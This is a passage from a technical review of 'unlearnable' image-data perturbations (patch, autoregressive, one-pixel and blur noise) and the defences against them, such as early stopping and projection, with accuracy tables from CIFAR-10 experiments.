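Final accuracy doesn't show this difference. The researchers' version of Fowl's targeted error-maximising noise, made with 250 steps per image, left the network at 8.15% accuracy, slightly above Fowl's best CIFAR-10 result of 6.25%. But the network reached 57.3% during training, and the researchers describe the noise as seven times less effective if training stops at epoch 8 (57.3 is about seven times 8.15). Eight of the 25 perturbations gave a final accuracy below 15%, but peak accuracy for those eight ranged from 24.51% to 70.20%.

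The table gives the results for the two synthetic noises. The second column counts the random numbers in each class's pattern.

| Noise | Random numbers per class | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 3 | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 patches | 6 | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 patches | 12 | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 patches | 48 | 24.54% | 20.32% |
| 64 patches | 192 | 33.21% | 13.00% |
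| 128 patches | 384 | 44.26% | 12.22% |
| 1,024 patches | 3,072 | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| 2×2 cosine block | 12 | 53.51% | 45.36% |
| 3×3 cosine block | 27 | 43.36% | 42.71% |
| 4×4 cosine block | 48 | 48.59% | 48.59% |
| 5×5 cosine block | 75 | 47.16% | 29.12% |
| 6×6 cosine block | 108 | 51.04% | 39.40% |
| 7×7 cosine block | 147 | 53.72% | 32.74% |
| 8×8 cosine block | 192 | 75.96% | 41.54% |

Four patches gave the lowest peak of all 25 perturbations, and sixteen patches gave almost the same peak. The best calculated noise was Huang's class-wise version, with a peak of 33.22%. The researchers concluded that patch noise is learned quickly but is "slightly perceptible", and that low-frequency noise doesn't lower test accuracy enough.

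The paper gives one figure for each noise, with no spread over repeated random draws, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. This matters most for low-frequency noise, where the researchers report that larger blocks seemed to take longer to learn and to have higher peaks, but the 2×2 block has a higher peak than the next four sizes. Only the jump at 8×8 is clearly larger than the other differences. The result for four patches is better supported, since Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, rebuilt the noise and measured a final accuracy of 10.32%, and Zhu's team measured 13.90%.

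### Why one patch is too few

One patch can have only 2³ = 8 colours, so at least two of the ten classes must share one. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the odds are easy to work out. With n patches there are M = 8ⁿ possible patterns, and if each is equally likely, the chance that all ten classes get different ones is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{9}\left(1-\frac{i}{M}\right)$$

This comes to zero for one patch, about 48% for two (M = 64) and about 99% for four (M = 4,096).

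With one patch, the ten classes have on average only 5.9 different colours between them. A network that used only the added colour could classify at most about 59% of the training images correctly, by picking one class for each colour. To do better, a network has to use the photographs. According to Sandoval-Segura's 2023 paper, class-wise patterns are always linearly separable as long as no two are the same. One patch is the only noise in the table that is certain to give at least two classes the same pattern.

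Shared patterns are probably only part of the explanation. A single patch shifts the colour of the entire image, and photographs differ in average colour by much more than eight steps out of 255. Even with ten distinct tints, the added colour would be hard for a network to distinguish from the natural one. With two or more patches, the network can compare different parts of the same image.

Results on datasets with more classes suggest that a few shared patterns do little to weaken the noise. The chance that at least two of CIFAR-100's 100 classes share a four-patch pattern is about 70%, and TinyImageNet's 200 classes should contain about five such pairs. Yet when Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with four-patch noise, the highest accuracy was only 13.17% on CIFAR-100 and 10.80% on TinyImageNet, lower than for any of the other four perturbations they tried on both datasets.

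### Patches against smooth noise of the same complexity

Four patches and a 2×2 cosine block both use 12 random numbers per class, but their peak accuracies are 24.51% and 53.51%. The same comparison is possible for 48 and 192 numbers. Patches do better each time:

| Random numbers per class | Patches: peak | Cosine block: peak | Share of the patch noise inside that cosine block |
|---|---|---|---|
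| 12 | 4 patches: 24.51% | 2×2: 53.51% | 82% |
| 48 | 16 patches: 24.54% | 4×4: 48.59% | 72% |
| 192 | 64 patches: 33.21% | 8×8: 75.96% | 67% |

Four-patch noise is mostly low-frequency noise with sharp edges added. The last column, which is calculated from the recipe and is not a result from the paper, gives the average share of a patch pattern's squared size that falls within the matching block of cosine coefficients. A single step from light to dark, halfway across or halfway down the image, has 81% of its squared size in the slowest cosine wave in that direction. Four-patch noise is also not especially local, since each square is 16 pixels wide, half the width of the picture. The results therefore don't show that convolutional networks prefer local patterns to low-frequency ones.

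Patch patterns are also stronger than smooth ones. Every value in a patch pattern is at the limit of the budget, 8/255, so its L2 norm is always 1.74. A smooth pattern reaches that limit only at its peaks. If the researchers scaled each smooth pattern until its largest value was 8/255, its L2 norm would typically be about 0.6 for a 2×2 block and 0.45 for an 8×8 block, by a rough calculation. Smooth patterns for different classes would then also be closer together. Two from 2×2 blocks would typically be about 0.8 apart in L2 norm, while two four-patch patterns are typically about 2.5 apart, and at least 1.0 apart unless they are identical.

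Low-frequency noise may therefore have done badly because it was weaker, and the largest block may have done worst partly because its peaks left the rest of the pattern weakest. The sharp edges of the patches could also have helped, since even a 3×3 filter can detect an edge. A fair test would give both noises the same L2 norm, or blur the patches and scale them back up. The researchers switched to a common L2 norm in *Autoregressive Perturbations* to "level the playing field" between methods.

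Comparing patch sizes is cleaner because the L2 norm stays the same. Peak accuracy rises from about 24.5% with sixteen patches to 66.58% with 1,024. A test by Zhu and colleagues suggests a likely reason. They took ResNet-18s trained on perturbed images and tested them on the patterns alone, adding random noise of ±32/255, four times the size of the patterns. The network trained on four patches was still right 75.58% of the time and the one trained on sixteen 78.78%, compared with 17.96% for the one trained on class-wise noise that was random at every pixel.

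Averaging over a 16×16 patch reduces independent noise of ±32/255 to a standard deviation of 2/255, well below the pattern's 8/255, and local filters can do this averaging in stages. If the pattern has a different value at every pixel, averaging neighbours destroys it along with the noise. A linear model that used the whole image could detect either pattern equally well, so the difference in the results suggests that the network relied on local averaging. This evidence is closer to the designers' idea than the comparison with smooth noise is. In training, the photograph itself acts as the noise, although its pixels are far from independent.

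### Does fast learning cause the damage?

The link between speed and peak accuracy is a correlation over 25 perturbations, which the researchers show in a scatter plot. The perturbations are seven versions of patch noise, seven of low-frequency noise, nine of error-maximising noise and two of error-minimising noise. Versions of the same type of noise resemble each other, so the 25 aren't independent pieces of evidence.

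The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 "arbitrarily", but justify it by noting that nearly 85% of the perturbations reached it by epoch 10. They checked the loss once per epoch, or every 391 training steps, so a pattern the network learned after 20 steps would get the same score as one it learned after 300.

Part of the correlation also comes from the measure itself. A network that didn't learn the added patterns would still eventually bring its training loss below 0.5 by learning the photographs. It would cross that threshold late and have a high test accuracy, so ineffective perturbations automatically count as slow. The measure doesn't separate how fast a network learns the pattern from how fast it learns the photograph, which is the comparison that matters for a shortcut.

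For patch noise, the researchers' own observations fit the rule badly. They report that networks generally learned the noise faster as the number of patches grew, but that there was a "sweet spot" at four and sixteen. Noise with 64, 128 and 1,024 patches had higher peaks than noise with four, when it should have had lower ones if speed were decisive. Perhaps a network can reduce the overall loss quickly with many-patch noise while still learning a good deal from the photographs in the first epochs.

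A direct test would change only the speed of learning. Zhu's team came closest by comparing learning rates. With an initial rate of 0.0001, a ResNet-18 didn't learn clean CIFAR-10 properly, but it still fitted perturbed training sets perfectly and reached a much higher peak test accuracy than at a rate of 0.01. The researchers concluded that networks do learn something useful from perturbed images but quickly forget it. Slower training seems to lengthen the period before the network comes to rely on the pattern, which supports the explanation based on speed. Peak accuracy therefore depends on the training settings as well as on the perturbation.

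When a training set mixes perturbed and clean images, a classifier adapts to the perturbed ones sooner, according to *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024). This comparison is better than one between separate training runs, because the same network learns from both kinds of image at the same time. The paper's method uses the difference to sort the data. It repeatedly trains a network on a random part of the mixture, stops early and tests the network on the rest, so that the clean images gradually become easier to identify. A pattern made to be learned fast would presumably be easier to detect this way.

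### Early stopping in practice

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call early stopping a passive defence. Practitioners routinely keep the version of a network that did best on held-out validation images, so even someone who doesn't suspect tampering might avoid the worst of the damage without new code, a new architecture or more data.

Early stopping can help only if the validation images are clean, rather than held out from the perturbed set. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on 16-patch noise classified 100% of perturbed validation images correctly and 15.27% of clean ones. Accuracy on perturbed validation images would keep rising as the network came to depend on the patches, so early stopping would select a network from too late in training.

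Peak accuracy is the better measure for a learner who does have clean images. Zhu's team repeated the measurement with four initial learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001, and the table compares their results for ResNet-18 with the original ones. The "highest" column gives the best accuracy across all epochs and all four rates, while the final accuracy is for an initial rate of 0.1.

| Perturbation | Peak, Sandoval-Segura | Highest, Zhu | Final, Zhu |
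|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patches | 24.51% | 32.06% | 13.90% |
| 16 patches | 24.54% | 35.81% | 19.86% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 40.80% | 10.09% |
| Error-maximising | 57.30% | 62.03% | 7.19% |
| Random class-wise values | 66.58% | 79.30% | 11.02% |

Trying more learning rates raised every peak but didn't change the order. The order is very different for final accuracy, where patch noise is the least effective of the five. Patch noise also gave lower peaks on other convolutional networks. Across VGG-16, ResNet-18, a wide ResNet and DenseNet-121, the highest accuracy was between 32.06% and 35.48% for four patches, compared with 69.47% to 81.84% for random class-wise values.

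Even peak accuracy understates what a learner with clean images can recover. In their 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed data and saved it after every epoch. They then retrained only the last layer of each saved network on 5,000 clean images. A network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy under this procedure, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that a network had learned something useful from the perturbed data.

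With four-patch noise, the best epoch gave 48.09%, about twice the original peak. The network had therefore learned some general features of the photographs, even though its own last layer made little use of them. With random class-wise values, the best result was 66.79%, but it came from the first epochs, and the useful features deteriorated afterwards. Class-wise error-minimising noise was the most destructive, with a best result of 34.09%, slightly below that of random weights, although its peak accuracy in the 2022 study had been higher than that of four patches. A low peak shows that a network classifies badly at every stage of training, but the network may still have learned something from the pictures.

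### Stronger adversarial attacks

Fowl's 250-step error-maximising noise worked where Huang's 20-step version had not, which suggested that a stronger attack on a trained network makes a better training perturbation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with nine kinds of error-maximising noise. They measured the strength of each by its *transferability*, the share of the perturbed training images that other networks, trained on clean CIFAR-10, misclassified. The table averages this share over a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet.

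PGD (projected gradient descent) is the repeated small-step attack that Fowl used. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of earlier ones. The functional attack recolours an image by mapping each colour to a new one. The researchers combined it with small spatial distortions and with PGD. The functional versions don't stay within the limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Images misclassified by other networks | Peak accuracy after training | Final accuracy after training |
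|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 33.63% | 71.18% | 25.27% |
| MI-FGSM, 100 steps | 41.46% | 69.05% | 14.58% |
| MI-FGSM, 250 steps | 38.12% | 70.20% | 12.36% |
| Functional | 59.64% | 87.09% | 86.93% |
| Functional and spatial | 84.52% | 83.82% | 83.37% |
| Functional, spatial and PGD | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

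The researchers concluded that stronger or more transferable attacks don't necessarily make more effective training perturbations. In their most striking case, the attack in the last row misled other networks about as often as 250-step PGD, but a network trained on its images still reached 80%. They also noted that increasing PGD from 100 to 250 steps raised the peak from 45.02% to 57.30%.

The comparison between 100 and 250 steps is unreliable, however, because the researchers calculated the 10-step and 100-step PGD noise on a ResNet-50 and all the other noise on a ResNet-18. Either the steps or the surrogate could have caused the difference. From 10 to 100 steps, with the same surrogate, the peak fell by more than 38 points. For MI-FGSM, also with a constant surrogate, the number of steps had almost no effect on the peak but halved the final accuracy.

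Among the six attacks that keep to the budget of 8/255, transferability predicts peak accuracy very well. Ranking the attacks by either measure gives the same order, except that the top two swap places. The functional attacks, which alter images in a different way and under different limits, don't fit this pattern. The evidence is therefore strong that transferability isn't *sufficient* for an effective training perturbation, but it doesn't show that a stronger attack of the same kind is useless.

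Misleading a trained network and teaching a new one are different tasks. Recolouring can push each photograph across a trained network's decision boundary without giving the photographs of one class a common pattern that a new network could learn. Class-wise random noise does give each class such a pattern. With 1,024 patches, it misled the four trained networks on only 12.14% of the images, but a network trained on it ended at 11.64% accuracy, level with the result for 100-step PGD.

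## From May 2022: autoregressive, single-pixel and blurring perturbations

The uniform squares in patch noise are easy for a network to detect, but people can also see them, and averaging all the images in a class can expose that class's pattern. In 2022 and 2023, researchers designed three kinds of noise without squares. Autoregressive noise relates each pixel to its neighbours by a fixed rule, the one-pixel shortcut recolours a single pixel, and CUDA blurs the images in each class with that class's own small filter. All three mark the class with a signal detectable within a few pixels, but none is built around low image frequencies.

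### A rule instead of a pattern

An autoregressive process computes each number in a sequence as a weighted sum of the numbers before it:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}$$

The usual definition also adds a random term at every step, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set it to zero in their 2022 work on autoregressive noise. If both coefficients are 0.5, each number is the average of the previous two, so a sequence that starts 1, 3 continues 2, 2.5, 2.25. The filter (0.5, 0.5, −1) subtracts each number from the value the rule predicts for it, so it returns zero everywhere on this sequence. A sequence that starts 4, 0 continues 2, 1, 1.5, and the filter returns zero everywhere on it too.

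In an image, the rule applies inside a 3×3 window, where eight values determine the ninth. For a CIFAR-10 image, the recipe is as follows:

1. Fill the first two rows and columns of a 36×36 grid with Gaussian random numbers.
2. Slide the window from left to right and top to bottom. At each stop, set the bottom-right value to a weighted sum of the other eight.
3. Do the same for the other two colours, each with its own eight coefficients.
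4. Cut off the first four rows and columns, scale the remaining 32×32 pattern to an L2 norm of 1 and add it to the image.

All images of a class share the same coefficients, but each starts from new random numbers, so the noise is sample-wise. The noise in two cat images can differ at any given pixel, but the relation between neighbouring values is the same wherever the pattern lies. Cropping therefore does little damage, whereas it ruined Yu's version of separable noise with independent pixels. A horizontal flip reverses this relation, so the network also needs a mirrored filter.

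The researchers found the coefficients by random search. They scaled each candidate set to sum to 1 and rejected any set that generated values that grew without limit or noise that barely triggered the filters of the classes already chosen. The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor, but the same coefficients work for any dataset with up to ten classes.

### A network with hand-set weights

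To show that a convolutional network can easily recognise this noise, the researchers built one without training it. Its first layer has one 3×3 filter per class, which returns zero on that class's noise. The network replaces negative responses with zero, takes each filter's largest response across the image, and subtracts it from 1 to get the class's score. The noise's own class therefore scores 1, and the other classes score less.

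The same calculation works in one dimension. Suppose class A uses the averaging rule and class B repeats the value two places back, so its filter is (1, 0, −1).

| Sequence | Responses of filter A | Responses of filter B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 2.5, 2.25 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0.5, −0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hand-set network classified 5,000 noise patterns from each of ten processes without error, but these patterns had not been added to photographs. In a perturbed photograph, one sharp edge could trigger all ten filters, and the network keeps only each filter's largest response.

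A trained network could use the same filters differently, identifying the class by comparing their responses over even areas of a photograph, such as a clear sky. Each filter's weights sum to zero, because the coefficients sum to 1 and the last weight is −1, so it returns almost nothing on an even area without noise. Convolution is linear, so the filter for the correct class responds to a perturbed photograph exactly as it would to the clean one, while the other filters also respond to the noise.

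A test by Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation, because filters whose weights sum to zero don't respond to a uniform shift in colour values. A network trained on images with autoregressive noise still classified 90.96% of held-out perturbed images correctly after the researchers subtracted 0.5 from every colour value, and 99.82% after they added 0.5.

### Accuracy with autoregressive noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on four perturbed datasets. One was STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 training images, each 96×96 pixels. All perturbations had an L2 norm of 1, or 3 on the larger STL-10 images, which is a root-mean-square change of about 4.6/255 in both cases. The table gives accuracy on clean test images at the end of training.

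| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.62% | 75.30% | 83.65% | 96.40% |
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 4.24% | 11.65% | 6.77% |
| 16 patches | 15.75% | 2.99% | 31.21% | 6.39% |
| 4 patches | 20.75% | 9.14% | 41.36% | 9.80% |
| Random class-wise values | 18.45% | 73.90% | 72.07% | 9.68% |
| Error-maximising | 16.84% | 4.87% | 17.26% | 80.80% |
| Error-minimising | 26.94% | 74.58% | 80.71% | 96.82% |

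The paper's comparison of datasets reverses the CIFAR-10 figures for error-maximising and error-minimising noise from the order used here. Its results for different architectures and augmentations agree with this order, so the dataset comparison probably contains a mistake.

Autoregressive noise did best on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, though its advantage over patches was large only on STL-10. On SVHN and CIFAR-100, 16 patches did slightly better. Autoregressive noise was also more consistent on CIFAR-10. Over nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, accuracy averaged 12.23% with a standard deviation of 1.22 points, compared with 18.73% and 5.52 points for 16 patches. Five other convolutional architectures scored between 9.24% and 15.17% with autoregressive noise.

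Autoregressive noise was less effective under the more common L-infinity budget of 8/255, where accuracy rose to 20.49%. The researchers had to scale down each whole pattern until its largest value fitted the budget, because clipping only the large values would have broken the autoregressive rule. In the group's April study, final accuracy under the same budget was 11.45% with four patches and 20.32% with sixteen. Autoregressive noise is therefore stronger than patches for a given L2 norm, but not for a given L-infinity norm.

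Strong augmentation had almost no effect on the autoregressive perturbation. Accuracy stayed between 11.23% and 11.90% with Cutout (which blanks out a square), CutMix (which pastes in part of another image) and Mixup. By contrast, Mixup raised accuracy with the four-patch perturbation from 20.75% to 40.60%. The researchers explain that these methods only remove or rescale pixels, and a filter that returns zero on a pattern also returns zero on a fainter copy. This explanation is incomplete for Mixup, which blends images of different classes, because neither class's filter returns zero on a blend of the two classes' patterns.

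Adding perturbed images to a small clean set also lowered accuracy. A network trained only on the clean 5% of the data reached 74.97%, but adding the other 95% with autoregressive noise reduced this to 62.69%, with a spread of 5.58 points over four runs. With 40% clean data, accuracy fell by only about three points.

### A single pixel as a shortcut

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, took locality to its limit by changing one pixel per image. Every image of a class has the same pixel replaced with the same colour. To choose the position p and colour ξ, they searched for the highest value of

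$$G_k(p,\xi)=\frac{\mathbb E[D]}{\mathrm{Var}[D]},\qquad D=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left|x_j(p)-\xi_j\right|$$

where D is the total change over red, green and blue, and the mean and variance are taken over the images of class k. A high value means that the new colour is far from the original in nearly every image. Each colour channel is either off or at full strength, so there are 32×32×8 = 8,192 candidates per class. The search took about 30 seconds and needed no surrogate network.

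A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and a DenseNet-121 reached 11.45%. The networks fitted the training images within a few epochs, much faster than clean ones. When the researchers chose the pixel's position and colour at random, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. The pixel therefore has to be the same throughout the class and also stand out consistently from the photographs.

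Low frequency can't explain this result, because the squared size of a one-pixel change is spread over the entire spectrum. Averaged over all positions, the lowest 8×8 cosine coefficients hold only one sixteenth of it. The shortcut doesn't rely on repetition within the image either, but the strength of the change to its one pixel makes up for that.

Wu's team also tested position and colour separately. Accuracy was 46.22% with a fixed position and random colours, and 85.34% with a fixed colour at varying positions. Photographs often contain black or white pixels anyway, so a fixed colour is a less reliable clue than a pixel that stands out at a known place. This helps explain an otherwise surprising result, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and should find a colour at any position. The comparison doesn't show that these networks generally prefer position to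 colour.

To check what the network had learned, the researchers moved each perturbation to another training image. The network predicted the perturbation's label 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for a network trained with error-minimising noise. The test may underestimate how much the network relies on the pixel. The shortcut replaces the pixel's colour, so adding the difference calculated for one photograph to another usually produces the wrong colour.

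Because the shortcut makes an extreme change to a single pixel, its resistance to adversarial training depends on the type of budget. Training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 cannot cancel a change of up to 255 steps in one pixel, and accuracy was only 11.08%, compared with 83.02% for error-minimising noise. An L2 budget of 2 can cancel the change, which has an L2 norm of at most 1.73. Accuracy then rose to 73.70%, about the same as the 73.45% from adversarial training on clean images at that budget.

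Cutout raised accuracy to 61.68%, because blanking out the pixel forces the network to use the rest of the image. When the researchers changed four pixels per image, Cutout helped much less, and accuracy was 20.15%.

### Blurring each class differently

In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) blurred the images instead of adding a pattern to them. For CIFAR-10, they gave each class a random 3×3 filter with one weight set to 1 and the other eight drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.3. They convolved every image with its class's filter and divided the result by its largest value. The eight smaller weights add up to 1.2 on average, so the pixel with weight 1 contributes roughly 45% of each new value and the other eight pixels contribute the rest. Processing CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds.

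Blurring leaves the inside of a plain area almost unchanged but smears sharp edges, so the change depends on the photograph and no single δ describes a class. It multiplies each frequency component of the image by a factor set by the filter. With the one-dimensional filter (a, 1, a), a uniform row is multiplied by 1+2a and a row that alternates between 10 and −10 by 1−2a. If a is 0.1, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, so the finest detail keeps two thirds of its strength relative to overall brightness. If a is 0.3, the factors are 1.6 and 0.4, and it keeps only a quarter. A network can learn the class from this loss of detail by comparing neighbouring pixels.

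A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred images reached 18.48% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 12.69% on CIFAR-100 and 8.96% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To check whether accuracy fell simply because blurring damages the photographs, the researchers applied one filter to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, and accuracy was still 90.47%. Tests on blurred images showed that the network had learned to recognise the filters. It classified 99.91% correctly when each image had the filter of its own class, but only 2.53% when each had the filter of another class.

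Adversarial training recovered less accuracy against CUDA's blurring than against most additive noise. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it raised accuracy to 44.40%, compared with 88.62% for error-minimising noise. The researchers attribute this to the larger change that blurring makes. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) found that the average L2 norm of CUDA's changes was at least 3.8 times that of the six other kinds of perturbation it compared. In *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the blur as multiplying each image by a matrix specific to its class, and base a defence on this description.

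Sadasivan and colleagues claim that CUDA's noise isn't linearly separable. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot of three classes, a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar points close together. But classes that overlap on such a map can still be linearly separable in the original space, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out about a different perturbation. Sadasivan and colleagues give a better reason in their theory of two artificial classes with Gaussian noise. Different filters give the classes different variances at each frequency, so the best boundary between them is curved. That supports the claim for the artificial data, but fitting a linear model to CUDA's actual perturbations would be a more direct test.

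### Testing linear separability in 2023

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran this kind of test on 11 sets of perturbations in 2023. Yu's team had found that linear models could classify every kind of calculated perturbation it tried, and Sandoval-Segura's team wanted to know whether this property was necessary. They subtracted the clean images from the perturbed ones and fitted logistic regression to the differences. It classified at least 99.93% of the perturbations correctly in each of ten sets. For autoregressive noise, its accuracy was only 39.58%, lower than the 53.88% it reached on clean images.

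A linear model does so badly because the recipe is equally likely to produce a pattern and its negative. Reversing the signs of the starting numbers reverses the sign of the whole pattern. A linear model scores each class with a weighted sum plus a constant, and only the weighted sum changes sign with the pattern. The model can therefore classify both versions correctly only for the class with the largest constant. For each of the other nine classes, it can get at most one of the two right. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy on new noise can't exceed (1 + 9×½)/10, or 55%. The hand-set network avoids this limit because it discards negative responses and keeps the largest one, neither of which a linear model can do.

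Results for perturbed images can differ from results for the perturbations alone. A linear model correctly classified 53.97% of images with autoregressive noise, almost the same share as for clean images. For the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, it fitted the separated perturbations almost perfectly but only 77.21% of the images. The images with that noise are therefore not fully linearly separable, but the noise itself is still consistent with Yu's finding about perturbations. The gap is larger for NTGA, whose perturbations are linearly separable even though a linear model correctly classified only 31.48% of the perturbed images, a smaller share than for clean ones.

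### Useful features in the trained networks

The researchers retrained only the last layer on clean images, as they had for patch noise. Autoregressive noise gave 58.73% accuracy at its best epoch, compared with 48.09% for four patches, 47.70% for the one-pixel shortcut and 35.97% for random weights. Six of the 11 sets scored at least ten points above the random network.

Networks trained on images with autoregressive noise learned useful features in the first epochs, but these features then deteriorated. In ordinary training, accuracy on clean images also peaked early, then fell to about 10%. A small network can recognise the noise, but a large one doesn't necessarily rely on it from the start. The final accuracies in the 2022 comparison don't reflect this early period, which matters to anyone who can stop training early.

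With targeted error-maximising noise, by contrast, the network's features improved throughout training, and retraining gave 69.99% accuracy. This fits Fowl's evidence that the noise contains features of real objects.

The results for autoregressive noise vary between architectures. A VGG-16 gained only 1.29 points over its random version, and a GoogLeNet did 7.96 points worse than its random version. Retraining the last layer also makes poor use of 5,000 clean images. In the 2022 study, a ResNet-18 trained only on the clean 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 81.01%, well above any network with a retrained last layer. The test measures how much information a network has taken from the photographs, which matters for privacy, but a good result doesn't mean the perturbed images are useful for building a classifier.

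### Removing the pattern by projection

If a linear model can find the planted patterns, a learner can use one to remove them. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues train logistic regression on the perturbed images for 20 epochs, which gives one weight vector per class, each with 3,072 values for CIFAR-10. These vectors form the columns of a matrix W. The researchers convert them into perpendicular vectors of unit length, which form the columns of a matrix Q, and remove every image's components along those directions:

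$$X_r=(I-QQ^{\top})X$$

They then train an ordinary network on the result. For example, a planted checkerboard of strength 1 turns a 2×2 block of a photograph with values 52, 48 / 48, 52 into 53, 47 / 47, 53. If the linear model has learned the checkerboard, projection turns the block into 50, 50 / 50, 50, removing both the planted pattern and the photograph's own variation in that direction.

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training used an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

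| Training images | No defence | Projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 90.16% | 87.16% |
| 4 patches | 10.32% | 86.87% | 85.74% |
| Random class-wise values | 10.03% | 90.37% | 86.36% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 87.94% | 11.77% |
| Yu and colleagues | 25.75% | 87.99% | 86.18% |
| NTGA | 40.78% | 82.21% | 84.85% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% | 85.64% |
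| *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 26.86% | 25.83% | 87.07% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 7.96% | 14.74% | 85.32% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% | 84.09% |

Projection works so well on additive class-wise noise because ten fixed patterns span at most ten directions, and removing the right ten removes the noise completely. In autoregressive noise, by contrast, the first two rows and columns of each colour's 32×32 pattern determine the rest. They contain 124 values, so across the three colours the noise of a single class can vary in up to 372 directions. Projection removes only ten directions in total, and the linear model can't find the right ones. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives this weakness as its reason for trying non-linear transformations.

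A simpler remedy, subtracting each class's average image from its training images, left accuracy at only 13.05% for Yu's noise and 12.62% for the one-pixel shortcut. The average contains real content as well as the perturbation, so subtracting it changes the photographs differently for each class. The learner can't do the same to test images, because their classes are unknown.

Projection lowers accuracy more when there are more classes. On clean CIFAR-100, where it removes 100 directions, accuracy fell from 74.14% to 26.78%. Even for random class-wise noise, projection recovered only 51.23% accuracy there, compared with 58.83% for adversarial training. The researchers expect the loss to matter less for high-resolution images, which have many more dimensions.

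### What remains of the separability account

Autoregressive noise shows that perturbations can work without being linearly separable, and the earlier experiments with unpatched noise and the least accessible directions had already shown that separability isn't enough. Ten of the 11 sets are still separable, but four of those ten use class-wise noise. Additive class-wise patterns are separable whenever no two are the same, so their separability is little help in explaining why perturbations work. The calculated sample-wise perturbations are more informative, because nothing in their design requires separability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that separable perturbations are an easy solution for the optimisation to find, but don't settle the reason.

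They propose that effective perturbations are "simple" in a broader sense than linear separability, since a small convolutional network with ten 3×3 filters can separate autoregressive noise, which a linear model can't do reliably. Whether a perturbation is simple then depends on the architecture of the network that has to learn it, which the explanation based on linear separability left out.

One could test this by tying each noise value to eight distant pixels instead of its neighbours. Reversing the signs would still limit a linear model to 55%, but no 3×3 filter could check the rule. If this noise harmed convolutional networks much less than the original noise, that would be good evidence that they exploit the local structure. If it harmed them as much, the fixed rule would matter more than the distance between the pixels.

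## How visible the patterns are, and what lower visibility costs

People who protect their photographs still want others to enjoy them, so a training perturbation should be easy for a network to learn and hard for a person to see. Yu and colleagues say a perturbation can be both. They planted shortcuts at a scale they call imperceptible, and networks still relied on them.

There is little evidence that such changes are imperceptible. In their April 2022 study of patch and low-frequency noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say earlier studies found that people cannot see changes within 8/255. They cite Huang's paper, but it only adopted that limit from other work. The April study also describes patch noise within the limit as slightly perceptible.

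### Why equal norms don't look equal

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* compares unrestricted and low-frequency adversarial perturbations on ImageNet photographs. The researchers could not see the unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 or even 32/255, but they could see the low-frequency ones at 16/255. They therefore question whether the L-infinity norm is a good measure of distortion. Their images were 299 pixels wide and the perturbation limit was at least twice the usual one, so the result doesn't show what people can see in a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255.

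Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, put numbers on this difference. They use the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change in contrast that a person can detect. Their formula, which comes from research on image compression, gives a threshold T for a wave of frequency f:

$$\log_{10}T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\,(\log_{10}f-\log_{10}f_{\min})^2$$

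Here f is measured in cycles per degree of the viewer's visual field, and f_min is the frequency that people see most easily. The angle θ depends on the wave's direction. With r = 0.7, diagonal waves need about 43% more contrast to be visible than horizontal or vertical ones. Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre. With their settings, K is about 2.9 and f_min is about 5.4 cycles per degree, which corresponds to a wave that repeats every six pixels. A wave with four times this frequency, or a quarter of it, needs about eleven times as much contrast to be visible.

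They apply the formula to the 64 cosine coefficients of an 8×8 block and double the results to get the thresholds they use. The table gives three of these as changes in pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, and compares them with a pattern that peaks at the usual budget of eight steps. The last two columns are calculated from the published thresholds.

| Pattern in an 8×8 block | Doubled threshold for the coefficient | Peak change at that threshold | Eight-step pattern relative to the threshold |
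|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 34.61 | 4.3 steps | 1.8 times |
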